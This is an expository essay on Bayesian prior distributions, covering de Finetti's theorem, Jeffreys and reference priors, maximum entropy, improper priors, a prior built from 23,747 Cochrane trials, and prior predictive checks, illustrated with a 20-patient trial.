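De Finetti thought probabilities should concern things people can observe, such as whether the next patient improves. He regarded parameters as abstractions, but explained why statisticians use them anyway.

Call a sequence of yes/no outcomes *exchangeable* if its order carries no information, so that the probability of any pattern depends only on how many yeses it contains. De Finetti's representation theorem covers sequences that could continue indefinitely. If such a sequence is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution p(θ) on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular pattern with s yeses in n outcomes has the probability

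∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ p(θ) dθ

The unknown θ is the long-run proportion of yeses. The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the binomial data model for a given sequence of yeses and noes, and p(θ) is a prior. Poirier's *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (2010) describes the person's beliefs as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments.

If a doctor about to treat three patients has a uniform p(θ), the probability is 1/4 that all three improve, 1/4 that none do, and 1/12 for each of the six other patterns. Before treatment begins, the doctor gives the third patient a probability of 1/2 of improving. If the first two improve, this rises to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. The doctor can learn from the outcomes because they are exchangeable but not independent. After 14 improvements in 20 patients, the same calculation gives 15/22 for the next patient, which is the posterior mean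 from the trial.

The doctor in this account judged only that the order of the patients didn't matter, and never chose a binomial model. The data model and the prior both followed from that judgement and the doctor's other opinions about the outcomes. Lindley concluded that the two are not essentially different, and that both are "expressions of Your uncertainty" (he addressed the analyst as "You"). Savage had said much the same to London statisticians in 1959, in a lecture that opens Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He thought data models are not really objective and only attract more agreement than priors, which are usually "conspicuously personal and vague".

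On the belief view, then, the likelihood is subjective as well as the prior. A colleague who knows that the surgeon was still learning during the first ten operations would not consider the patients exchangeable, and would reject the binomial model as well as the prior. This supports Gelman's claim that the same word should apply to both, though he reached it by treating the prior as a modelling assumption, whereas de Finetti regarded all modelling assumptions as opinions. A critic who wants to keep opinion out of science will find more to object to in de Finetti's view than in a subjective prior alone.

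The theorem does not always hold for short sequences. If you draw both balls from a bag holding one red and one black, red then black is as probable as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. But every mixture of coin tosses gives some probability to drawing the same colour twice, which is impossible here. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that a finite exchangeable sequence always has a similar representation if some of the weights in the mixture can be negative, but a prior can't have negative weights. To apply the theorem to 20 patients, an analyst therefore has to treat them as the start of a series that could continue indefinitely.

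### From coherent to reasonable

Coherence is a weak requirement. A doctor whose prior for the recovery rate is Beta(1, 1000) expects about one patient in a thousand to improve. After seeing 14 of 20 improve, they expect 1.5% of future patients to do so, yet no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against them. A doctor who gives zero probability to every rate above 10% is also coherent, though no data can change their mind about those rates, since zero times any likelihood is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on interpretations of probability gives an even stranger example, a person who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe.

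Some subjectivists forbid assigning probability zero to anything possible, which helps with the stubborn doctor but not with the other one. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach answered that Bayesian reasoning is like logic, which can be objectively valid whatever the premises. A writer in the magazine Inference replied that a man may validly deduce from his premises that he is Napoleon, but people want to know whether his conclusion is rational. Savage was willing to exclude priors that are unreasonable given the evidence, although he didn't propose a rule for doing so. Ramsey also wanted more than coherence. He thought the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are, a standard independent of the person's beliefs that betting arguments don't supply.

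Other subjectivists deny that personal means arbitrary. The physicist Giulio D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, argued that a person who must be ready to take either side of a bet has to be honest and use everything they know, including the fact that others would offer different odds. In his example, six boxes each hold five balls, with none, one, two, three, four or five of them white. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability that the next ball from that box is white is now 73%, up from 50% before the first draw. But no box has 73% white balls, and the share of white in repeated draws would settle near 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The 73% describes what people know about the box, and everyone with the same information arrives at it.

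But people agree here, as they do about the haemophilia carrier's daughter, only because a known process, the random choice of a box, fixes the starting probabilities. No such process fixes them for the recovery rate of a new drug. D'Agostini is right to demand honesty, but his demand depends on people having to bet on their beliefs, and researchers who publish a prior seldom have to.

In *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, Sprenger (2017) offers a different defence, arguing that a method is objective in a worthwhile sense if it exposes its assumptions to criticism. The case study is a set of nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence for precognition, the ability to sense future events. Eight of the nine had p-values below 0.05. Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the data with *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the data are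 under one hypothesis than under another. Calculating one requires a prior for the size of the effect, supposing the effect exists. Wagenmakers's group used a very wide standard prior, which put a 6% probability on effects of more than ten standard deviations. Bem and two colleagues objected that effects in psychology are usually around a quarter of a standard deviation, and put 90% of their own prior between −0.5 and 0.5. For the first experiment, the Bayes factor in favour of precognition was 1.6 with the wide prior and 4.9 with the narrow one.

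Both sides could see exactly where they disagreed, and went on to argue about how large the effects in published psychology are. Wagenmakers's group also repeated the analysis with many different prior widths, and only one of the nine experiments gave stable evidence for precognition. Sprenger doubts that users of p-values could have had such a productive argument, because their method does not include a judgement about which effect sizes are plausible.

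Open criticism is the best reply that subjectivists have to Kass, who objected that one purpose of science is to get beyond personal decisions. Savage replied that opinions converge as evidence accumulates, but Sprenger concedes that the convergence theorems concern unlimited data and don't show how quickly agreement comes. Ritov has a separate objection, about models with many parameters. Open criticism also works with small amounts of data. It requires analysts to state their priors and give reasons for them, but nobody has to believe those priors. Wagenmakers's group started from a standard formula, which was no harder to criticise for being standard.

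### Whether the theorems make the belief reading compulsory

The theorems show less than Kass concluded from them. Savage's theorem establishes that a person whose preferences satisfy seven axioms acts *as if* they had probabilities. Several philosophers have pointed out that the same preferences also fit descriptions in which the person's degrees of belief don't follow the rules of probability, so the theorem alone can't establish what those degrees of belief are. It also doesn't follow that every probability in a calculation is someone's degree of belief.

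De Finetti's theorem is even less tied to belief. Suppose a mint produces bent coins whose chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone picks a coin at random and keeps tossing it. The tosses are exchangeable, so the theorem applies. Here the prior p(θ) is the distribution of bias among the coins, which anyone could measure by testing enough of them. Kass's pragmatist and Ritov's model-based Bayesian can use the theorem as freely as de Finetti did.

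Not all subjectivists insist on the betting interpretation. In his *Comment on "Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics"* (2017), Sprenger takes a prior to be conditional on the model, so he denies that the prior fixes odds on whether hypotheses are true.

The belief reading is sometimes hard to escape. A doctor who must decide tomorrow whether to prescribe the new drug, and has no records of similar ones, can only use their own judgement of how well it is likely to work. The theorems are useful to that doctor, who will do better with coherent opinions than with incoherent ones. A statistician who reports the trial of 20 patients in a journal can, like Kass's pragmatist, present the probability of 0.96 from the uniform prior as a consequence of stated assumptions. Coherence doesn't require the statistician to think that a recovery rate of 1% was as plausible beforehand as one of 50%.

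## Priors chosen by a general rule

Coherence leaves the choice of starting probabilities to each person. Many statisticians have tried to remove that choice by finding a rule that supplies a prior for any problem of a given kind, so that everyone who follows the rule starts with the same prior. A prior chosen this way is called a *default prior*. Statisticians have also called such priors "vague", "noninformative", "reference" and "objective", but *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues, 2018) notes that some of these names are misleading.

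### The principle of indifference

Laplace's rule was to give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named this the *principle of indifference*, according to the review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025). The principle works well for dice and cards, whose physical symmetry shows which outcomes to treat alike.

In other cases, the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat Shafer's example of the star Sirius. If the possibilities are life in orbit around it or no life, the principle of indifference gives life a probability of 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, life gets 1/3. Kass and Wasserman don't consider this a serious problem in practice, because scientists use their judgement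 to pick a list that suits the question. That is fair, but it relies on the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

For a continuous quantity, choosing a scale takes the place of choosing a list. The uniform prior for the 20 patients is on the recovery rate θ, but medical statisticians often work with the *log odds*, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which is zero at a rate of one half and can take any positive or negative value. Someone who knows nothing about the rate knows nothing about its log odds either, so a uniform prior on the log odds seems to express ignorance just as well. But a uniform prior on the log odds gives rates between 1 and 10% the same weight as rates between 10 and 55%, while a uniform prior on the rate gives the second range five times the weight of the first.

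After 14 improvements in 20, the posteriors are:

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the rate | Beta(15, 7) | 0.682 | 0.961 |
| Jeffreys's prior | Beta(14.5, 6.5) | 0.690 | 0.965 |
| Uniform on the log odds | Beta(14, 6) | 0.700 | 0.968 |

So a prior that represents ignorance on one scale does not represent it on another. Here the choice hardly matters, because the means differ by less than 0.02 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.10.

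### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer on every scale, and he published one in 1946. For a single parameter it is

π(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = E[−d²/dθ² log P(data | θ)]

Here π(θ) is the prior density and I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the logarithm of the likelihood bends at θ, averaged over the data expected if θ were the true value. A sharper bend means a more precise estimate, with a standard error of roughly 1/√I(θ). Jeffreys's prior therefore gives about the same probability to every stretch of the scale that is one standard error wide.

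For n patients, I(θ) is n/(θ(1 − θ)). With 20 patients, the standard error is 0.11 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.07 at a rate of 0.9, so the prior is higher near 0 and 1. The prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution.

The rule is *invariant*, meaning that it gives equivalent priors whichever scale the analyst uses. Converting a probability density from θ to another scale φ multiplies it by |dθ/dφ|, and converting the Fisher information multiplies it by (dθ/dφ)². The square root of the Fisher information is therefore multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, just as a density is. If φ is the log odds, for example, dθ/dφ is θ(1 − θ). Applying the rule to the rate and then converting the prior gives a density proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)), and so does applying the rule directly to the log odds.

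Jeffreys's prior for a standard deviation σ keeps its form when the units change. It is proportional to 1/σ, so it gives the range from 1 to 2 feet the same weight as the range from 10 to 20 feet. Converting to metres multiplies both ends of each range by the same number, so the two weights stay equal. The prior also keeps its form if the analyst switches from the standard deviation to the variance. Without such a rule, nineteenth-century statisticians put constant priors on σ, σ², 1/σ² or log σ, and reached different posteriors for a normal mean from the same data, as James Berger (2025) describes in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*.

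Invariance makes analysts agree, but their shared answer can still be poor. Berger, a statistician who has spent decades developing default priors, calls the rule "great" for one parameter and "bad in higher dimensions". In one of his examples, three observations fall into 1,000 possible categories, two of them in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's rule in effect adds half an observation to every category. The 998 empty categories get 499 imaginary observations in total, and the two categories that hold all the data get a combined probability of only 4/503, or 0.8%. Jeffreys himself saw this kind of problem. When both the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution were unknown, he rejected the prior from his own general rule and treated the two parameters separately.

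### Reference priors

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which an analyst can expect to learn the most from the data. The physics paper *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains the construction, which goes roughly like this:

1. Measure how far a posterior has moved from the prior by the average of log(posterior/prior), taken over the posterior.
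2. Average this distance over all the data sets that the trial might produce, given the prior and the data model. The result is the information that the analyst expects to gain.
3. Imagine repeating the whole trial k times and let k grow without limit. So much data would reveal the parameter exactly, so the expected gain now measures everything that the analyst doesn't yet know, or the *missing information*.
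4. Choose the prior that makes the missing information as large as possible.

The imaginary repetitions are necessary because, for a single trial, the prior that the rule selects usually puts all its probability on a few separate values that change with the number of patients.

For one parameter in an ordinary problem, Bernardo's method gives Jeffreys's prior, so the result for the 20 patients is the same. With several parameters, the analyst names the one of interest and the method deals with the others in a set order, so the prior depends on which parameter is of interest. For the problem with 1,000 categories, Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, derive a separate posterior for each category. Their formula gives the category with two observations an average probability of 0.625, the one with a single observation 0.375, and every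 empty one 0.125. Given only three observations, each figure is defensible for a single category, but the 1,000 averages add up to about 126 instead of 1. To get a single prior for all the categories, Berger and colleagues recommend adding a thousandth of an observation to each. The averages are then about 0.5, 0.25 and 1/4,000, which add up to 1.

### Maximum entropy

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that people with limited information should choose the probabilities with the greatest *entropy* among those that fit what they know. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p, which is largest when they are all equal, so with no other information the rule gives the same result as the principle of indifference. If one knows that the rolls of a loaded die average 4.5, the rule gives a six a probability of about 0.35 and a one about 0.05, with the other faces in between.

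Kass and Wasserman report that maximum entropy has been very successful in image processing, among other fields, but they also describe a conflict with Bayes's rule. Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives all six faces equal probability. If we learn that a roll came up odd, Bayes's rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we treat "odd" as a second constraint and maximize entropy again, we get about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because the method keeps the average at 3.5.

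When the unknown is continuous, maximum entropy also requires the analyst to choose the scale on which probability counts as evenly spread, because the entropy of a density is relative to that scale. If the analyst chooses the recovery rate as the scale, the method gives a uniform prior on the rate for the 20 patients. Kass and Wasserman observe that choosing the scale is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

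### How much a flat prior assumes

People often use flat priors because they want the data to determine the result, but a flat prior can lead to surprisingly strong conclusions. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, consider a study whose estimate of a treatment effect is exactly one standard error above zero. Most researchers would treat this as little more than noise. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation. It gives a probability of 0.84 that the effect is positive, so someone who accepted it would offer odds of about five to one on a positive effect, even though the data are very weak.

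The same calculation gives a frequentist a one-sided p-value of 0.16, but a frequentist doesn't read it as odds. The odds come from the prior. A prior that is flat from −1,000 to +1,000 standard errors puts 99% of its probability on effects more than ten standard errors from zero, and few treatments have effects that large. Using a very wide normal distribution instead changes almost nothing. Gelman and Yao suggest that a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one standard error, is often more reasonable, because researchers usually plan studies just large enough to detect the effect they hope for. That prior lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.76, or odds of about three to one.

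The flat prior nevertheless has an excellent repeated-sampling record here. Its 95% intervals are the same as the classical ones, and 95% of them contain the true effect. This doesn't make the bets profitable, because the 95% is an average over every estimate a study might produce, while the bettor looks only at studies whose estimates were one standard error above zero. If true effects follow Gelman and Yao's normal prior, 76% of the effects in those studies are positive, and someone who keeps risking £5 to win £1 loses an average of 44p a bet. Gelman and Yao's objection therefore depends on what effects researchers study, which one can investigate by looking at past studies. If most effects were large, the five-to-one bets would make money.

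Flat priors can cause larger errors when there are many parameters. Kass and Wasserman describe a problem raised by the statistician Bradley Efron. Suppose 100 quantities are all truly zero, and a researcher measures each once, with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher wants to estimate the sum of the squares of the true values, which is zero. Measurement error alone makes the squares of the measurements add up to about 100. The usual classical estimate subtracts 100 to correct for this, but the posterior mean under flat priors, which look harmless for each quantity separately, adds another 100 and comes out near 200.

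### Priors that do not add up to one

Many default priors are *improper*, meaning that they are not probability distributions because their total weight is infinite and cannot be scaled to 1. For example, a uniform prior on the log odds gives equal weight to every interval of the same width, from minus infinity to infinity. Analysts still use such priors in Bayes's rule, hoping that the posterior will be proper.

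This worked for 14 improvements out of 20. If all 20 patients had improved, it would have failed, because the product of prior and likelihood would also have had an infinite total, concentrated near a recovery rate of 100%. The uniform prior on the rate would still have given a posterior mean of 0.955, and Jeffreys's prior 0.976. Limiting the log odds to a wide range doesn't solve the problem, because the wider the range, the closer the posterior gets to certainty that everyone recovers.

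Berger and colleagues justify improper priors as limits. Cutting off the prior at wider and wider bounds gives a series of proper priors, and their posteriors converge on the one from the improper prior, provided that posterior is proper, meaning it has a finite total. Checking this can be difficult in complicated models. One of their examples would fit a study of several hospitals, where the unknown is how much the hospitals' true averages vary. A common default prior gives an improper posterior. A common "vague" replacement gives a proper posterior, but one that puts almost all its probability on practically no variation, whatever the data. They conclude that the replacement hides the problem. Analysts still have to check case by case. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, tried three formal rules on one distribution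 and found that two gave proper posteriors and one did not.

Gelman's own advice on this has changed. In 2006 he wrote in a blog post, *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, that Berger favoured certain improper priors unnecessarily, and that proper but vague priors made more sense, along with checks of the model. By 2020 he and Yao held that a vague prior was no cure for the five-to-one bets, although it is proper. (Very wide priors cause a further problem in tests of whether an effect is exactly zero.)

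### Kass and Wasserman's verdict

Under several formal rules, the prior also depends on the data model, including the plan for when to stop collecting data. Suppose the researchers had planned to treat patients until 14 had improved, and this took 20 patients. The likelihood is still proportional to θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶, so the data carry the same information about the rate. But the Fisher information is different, because different results were possible, and Jeffreys's prior becomes proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2). This changes the posterior mean from 0.690 to 0.683. Nobody's opinion of a drug should depend on when the researchers planned to stop, so Jeffreys's prior can't describe anyone's beliefs about the drug. Berger (2006), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, accepts this as a necessary drawback of objectivity and adds that the differences are usually tiny, as they are here.

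Kass and Wasserman reviewed more than a dozen ways of constructing priors and assumed that "noninformative" has no unique definition. Many of the methods lead to Jeffreys's rule or a variant of it, which they call "the default among the defaults". Their main conclusion is that reasonable default priors all give much the same result when the sample is large, and even an improper posterior may then be a technicality. They think it is dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. They consider telling these two situations apart the biggest open problem. Comparing two default priors helps only a little, and the only completely reliable way to learn how an informative prior would change the answer is to try one.

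### Whether a convention is objective

In 1931 Jeffreys wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given evidence, and that anyone who assigns a different one "is simply wrong". By 1955 he thought there might be many equally good methods, and that scientists could settle on one by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman say most of the field has moved in the same direction, from priors that represent ignorance to priors that people agree to use.

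Berger defends default priors mainly by pointing to the problems that arise without them and to how well they perform. When he worked on a model of car fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, he asked engineers for their priors on some of them. The engineers needed extensive training, because at first they understated their uncertainty so badly that their distributions almost never overlapped with one another.

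Berger tests the performance of Jeffreys's prior on a problem from medical testing, estimating the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. This depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test is wrongly positive. Berger put Jeffreys's prior on each of the three rates, estimated each from 20 people, and simulated many data sets with true rates of 10%, 90% and 10%. An ideal 95% interval misses the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. The Bayesian intervals missed 2.2% and 2.5% of the time, while a standard classical method missed only 0.2% and 0.03%, so its intervals were much wider than necessary. A more elaborate classical method came much closer to the Bayesian result. For a single parameter, Welch and Peers proved in 1963 that the gap between the actual and stated coverage of a one-sided interval from Jeffreys's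 prior shrinks at a rate of 1/n as the sample size n grows. With most other priors the rate is only 1/√n.

This is good evidence for using default priors to construct intervals. It is weaker evidence for reading the resulting posteriors as probabilities about a particular treatment, because the flat prior that produced the bad bets Gelman and Yao describe also has exact coverage.

Berger's paper drew sharp replies from other Bayesians. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted his language was inflammatory and accepted that weakly informative priors are useful. In *Coherence and calibration*, David Draper argued that all Bayesian work is inherently subjective and that diffuse priors help with calibration only sometimes. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and his subjectivist opponent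 Michael Goldstein would very probably reach similar conclusions from the same data.

Recent defenders of formal priors claim less than Jeffreys did in 1931. Berger and colleagues call most attempts to define objectivity formally "misguided" and say "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They look for priors that in some sense carry little information and that perform well in repeated use. In their view, these priors become objective because the profession agrees to use them. The publisher's description of their book *Objective Bayesian Inference* (2024) calls it a misconception that Bayesian analysis is more subjective than classical statistics. The profession has not yet agreed on which priors to use. *Possibilistic inferential models* reports no consensus on which default priors are right, if any are, and *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) uses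 the uniform, Jeffreys and reference priors side by side and calls all three objective. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors often produce excellent answers, but objects to presenting them as objective descriptions of ignorance.

Agreeing on a prior is only partly like agreeing on a unit of measurement. A length in feet converts exactly into metres, so the choice of unit doesn't change the length. But posterior means of 0.682 and 0.690 under different priors are different answers, so people who agree on a prior are also agreeing on which answer to accept.

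A conventional prior still removes the analyst's personal choice. Committing to the rule in advance also answers Mayo's worry that a Bayesian could adjust the prior until the posterior looked right. The significance cut-off of 0.05 is objective in the same limited way, though a default prior can be less arbitrary because its performance in repeated sampling is a reason to prefer it. Berger's reasons for keeping the word "objective" have more to do with reputation than with method. He agrees that no statistical analysis is truly objective, but argues that the profession hurts itself by not using attractive names.

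Agreeing on a prior doesn't make it true. If a journal required Jeffreys's prior for every trial like that of the 20 patients, all its authors would report the same posterior from the same data. But they would also all have started from a 41% probability that the treatment helps either fewer than one patient in ten or more than nine in ten. A doctor who has seen the results of many similar drugs could judge whether that is plausible.

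## Priors taken from data and tested against data

Some priors are more than conventions, because they describe something that anyone could measure. Bayes's own example is one, and it has both of the anchors Gelman named, physical randomization and calibration.

### Bayes's table

On Ritov's reading, the uniform prior in Bayes's essay follows from the way someone throws balls onto a table. Ritov adds that the argument still works if the table slopes and balls tend to roll towards one end, as long as θ stands for the probability that a ball stops to the right of the mark and not for the share of the table on that side. The thrower only has to throw every ball the same way.

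If 14 of 20 balls stop to the right of the mark, the arithmetic is the same as for the 20 patients, and the posterior probability that θ is above one half is 0.96. Here anyone can check that figure by repeating the game. If it is played 100,000 times, with a new mark each time, about 4,800 games will end with exactly 14 balls on the right. In about 96% of those games, a ball is more likely to stop to the right of the mark than to its left. The posterior from Bayes's table is therefore calibrated.

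Bayes limited his result to events about whose probability we know nothing beforehand, and Ritov thinks it applies only where the underlying mechanism justifies the uniform prior. To make a similar claim about a drug, an analyst needs a collection of comparable cases, which statisticians call a *reference set*, in place of the repeated games. Genetics provides one for the haemophilia carrier's daughter, but for a new drug someone has to assemble it from past research.

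### A prior from 23,747 trials

Whether Gelman and Yao's five-to-one bets lose money depends on what effects researchers usually study. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) examined this in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, using one main result from each of 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a leading collection of reviews of medical research. They recorded each estimated effect and its standard error. Dividing the estimate by the standard error gives the *z-value*, and a z-value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

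The variation in true effects from trial to trial can be estimated, even though no trial's true effect can be observed. A z-value is the sum of the *signal-to-noise ratio* (the true effect divided by the standard error) and random noise with a variance of 1. Van Zwet and colleagues found that a mixture of four normal distributions, all centred on zero, fitted the z-values well. They then subtracted 1 from each variance to remove the noise. For example, one distribution's standard deviation fell from 1.71 to √(1.71² − 1), or about 1.4. Together, the four corrected distributions form a prior for the signal-to-noise ratio of a new trial.

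According to this prior, half of all trials have a true effect smaller than 0.84 standard errors. The median trial had only a 13% chance of a significant result, although researchers usually plan for 80 or 90%. Van Zwet and colleagues think many treatments work less well than researchers had hoped, and they don't conclude that the planning was wrong.

Now suppose a new trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 9.8 points more than a placebo does, with a standard error of 5. The z-value is 1.96, so the result is just significant. The calculation with the Cochrane prior goes like this:

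| Part of the mixture | Share of trials | Standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratio | Share given a z-value of 1.96 | Multiply the estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.64 | 26% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.38 | 36% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.18 | 34% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 7% | 5.56 | 4% | 0.97 |

Bayes's rule converts the second column into the fourth, giving less weight to the part with the smallest effects because a z-value of 1.96 is less common there. The multiplier in each row is τ²/(τ² + 1), where τ is the standard deviation in the third column. The weighted average of the multipliers is 0.63, so the estimate shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.2. The probability that the drug beats the placebo is 0.93, compared with 0.975 under a flat prior.

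For a trial whose estimate is one standard error from zero, the Cochrane prior gives a probability of 0.76 that the true effect has the same sign as the estimate. Gelman and Yao got the same figure from the prior they suggested. Across trials like these, someone who staked five to win one on the signs matching would lose money.

### Checking calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 90% of the days to which they gave a 90% chance of rain. A drug's true effect can't be observed directly as rain can, so calibration has to be checked against something observable, such as the results of repeat trials.

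If a second team repeated the blood-pressure trial with the same number of patients, a flat prior would imply a 50% chance of another significant result in the same direction, while the Cochrane prior would imply 29%. Enough repeated trials could show which figure is closer to the actual rate. Van Zwet and colleagues believe that overestimated effects explain much of why attempts to replicate studies so often disappoint.

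Calibration also depends on which trials one counts, since the 95% of a confidence interval is an average over all trials. Under the Cochrane distribution, the usual 95% interval contains the true effect about 99% of the time when the estimate is close to zero, but only about 87% of the time when the estimate is three standard errors away. Readers who look up striking results are therefore relying on intervals that are less reliable than 95%. Van Zwet and colleagues' intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time at every z-value, if the distribution they fitted is right and the new trial resembles those in the database.

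### Choosing the reference set

Those two conditions are the weak point of the method. Van Zwet and colleagues expect both frequentists and Bayesians to object that a new trial isn't exchangeable with tens of thousands of old ones. A frequentist may prefer to treat the trial as one of an infinite series of trials just like it. A Bayesian may know much more about the drug than can be learned from a broad average over all of medicine.

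A different reference set gives a different prior. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), van Zwet and Gelman used only efficacy comparisons with a placebo from phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials that companies run before seeking approval. This left 178 z-values. Drugs that reach phase 3 have usually shown some promise, and the true effects in these trials tend to be larger compared with their standard errors. The blood-pressure result then looks like this:

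| Prior | Estimated effect | Probability that the drug beats the placebo | Chance that an identical trial is significant again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9.8 points | 0.975 | 50% |
| All 23,747 trials | 6.2 points | 0.928 | 29% |
| 178 phase 3 trials | 8.5 points | 0.966 | 42% |

Both priors from past trials can be calibrated, each for its own collection. A new phase 3 trial against a placebo belongs to both collections. The narrower one is more relevant, but its 178 results give a much less precise estimate of the distribution than the 23,747 in the broader one.

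Researchers also make many smaller choices. The Cochrane data contain more than 400,000 records, and van Zwet and colleagues kept only one efficacy result per trial and dropped z-values of 20 or more. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* starts from the same rules, but also leaves out trials with fewer than ten participants and allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples. *How large should the next study be* uses 45,955 z-values from the same database. All these analyses assume that the published estimates are unbiased. If disappointing trials tend to go unpublished, the fitted prior is too optimistic, and a larger collection of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias.

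So a prior from past data still depends on the analyst's choices, but other people can inspect those choices, which they can't do with a hunch. Gelman and Hennig ask for a "paper trail" from outside information through the assumptions to the conclusions, and the Cochrane prior has one. A critic who thinks the phase 3 trials are the right comparison can make the case, recompute the answer and see how much it changes. But the critic can't prove from the one new trial which collection it belongs to.

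Van Zwet and colleagues suggest using the broad average as a bound on a drug's probability of success. It can be a lower bound for a Bayesian with reasons for optimism about the drug, and an upper bound for one with reasons for pessimism.

### Prior predictive checks

As Wagenmakers points out, a prior and a data model together predict the data. The *prior predictive check* is a formal test based on this, in which an analyst compares the predicted results with the real one. George Box, a British statistician, described checks of this kind in 1980.

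Suppose a doctor has records of similar drugs, under which about 30% of patients improved, and chooses the prior Beta(6, 14) for the recovery rate. For a trial of 20 patients, the check has four steps:

1. Draw a recovery rate at random from the prior.
2. Simulate 20 patients with that recovery rate and count how many improve.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times to see how the counts vary.
4. Work out how often a simulated count is at least as improbable as the real one.

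Under this prior, the doctor should expect about six patients to improve. Fourteen or more improve in only 0.75% of the simulations. Such a mismatch is a *prior-data conflict*, and it should make the doctor doubt that the new drug resembles the old ones.

A conflict between prior and data can also come from a bad data model or from luck. For yes-or-no outcomes, the order of the results can be used to check the model separately from the prior. If 14 of 20 patients improve, the binomial model makes every order of the 14 improvements and 6 failures equally probable, whatever the recovery rate is. An odd order, such as all the failures coming first, is therefore evidence against the binomial model, whatever the prior. If the order looks unremarkable, a surprising total suggests a problem with the prior.

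A vague prior passes this check too easily. Under the uniform prior, all 21 possible counts are equally probable, so none can be surprising.

Pearl's objection that a single recovery rate can't expose a wrong prior is much weaker against the Cochrane prior, because that prior describes thousands of effects and one can compare the whole predicted spread of z-values with the real one. For example, the prior implies that about 28% of new trials will be significant, which one could check by counting the significant results in the next thousand trials.

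### Whether data can refute a belief

Strict subjectivists forbid analysts to revise a prior after a failed check. Gelman and Hennig argue that a subjectivist's prior isn't open to falsification, because the person has to fix it before seeing the data, and changing it afterwards violates coherence. Every later decision must already be built into the prior. In their example, someone judges a series of yes-or-no outcomes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and then observes 20 zeros, 20 ones and 10 more zeros. Under that assumption, the chance that 20 ones among 50 outcomes would all fall in a single block is less than one in a trillion. Yet the person "cannot drop this assumption later, whatever the data are". If they started with a uniform prior, they would have to give the next outcome a 0.40 probability of being a one, just as if the 20 ones had been scattered.

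On his blog, Gelman objected to the doctrine that nobody can refute a subjective prior because it represents, by definition, what its owner thinks. He prefers to see a prior as a summary of scientific knowledge, and therefore as an approximation that can be wrong. A reader then offered a prior for the length of his car, a normal distribution with a mean of 13 feet and a standard deviation of 7 feet. He knew that the car was longer than he was and fitted into a 20-foot garage. Another reader pointed out that this prior puts about 30% of its probability on lengths the first reader knew to be impossible, so it contradicted his knowledge even before anyone had measured the car.

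In *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Quentin Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that data can test subjective priors. Their example is an experiment in which nine-year-old Emily Rosa tested practitioners of "therapeutic touch", who claim to feel a human energy field. Each practitioner put both hands through a screen, and Rosa held her hand above one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The practitioner then guessed which hand it was. Fifteen practitioners made ten guesses each, and 70 of the 150 guesses were correct, slightly fewer than the 75 expected by chance.

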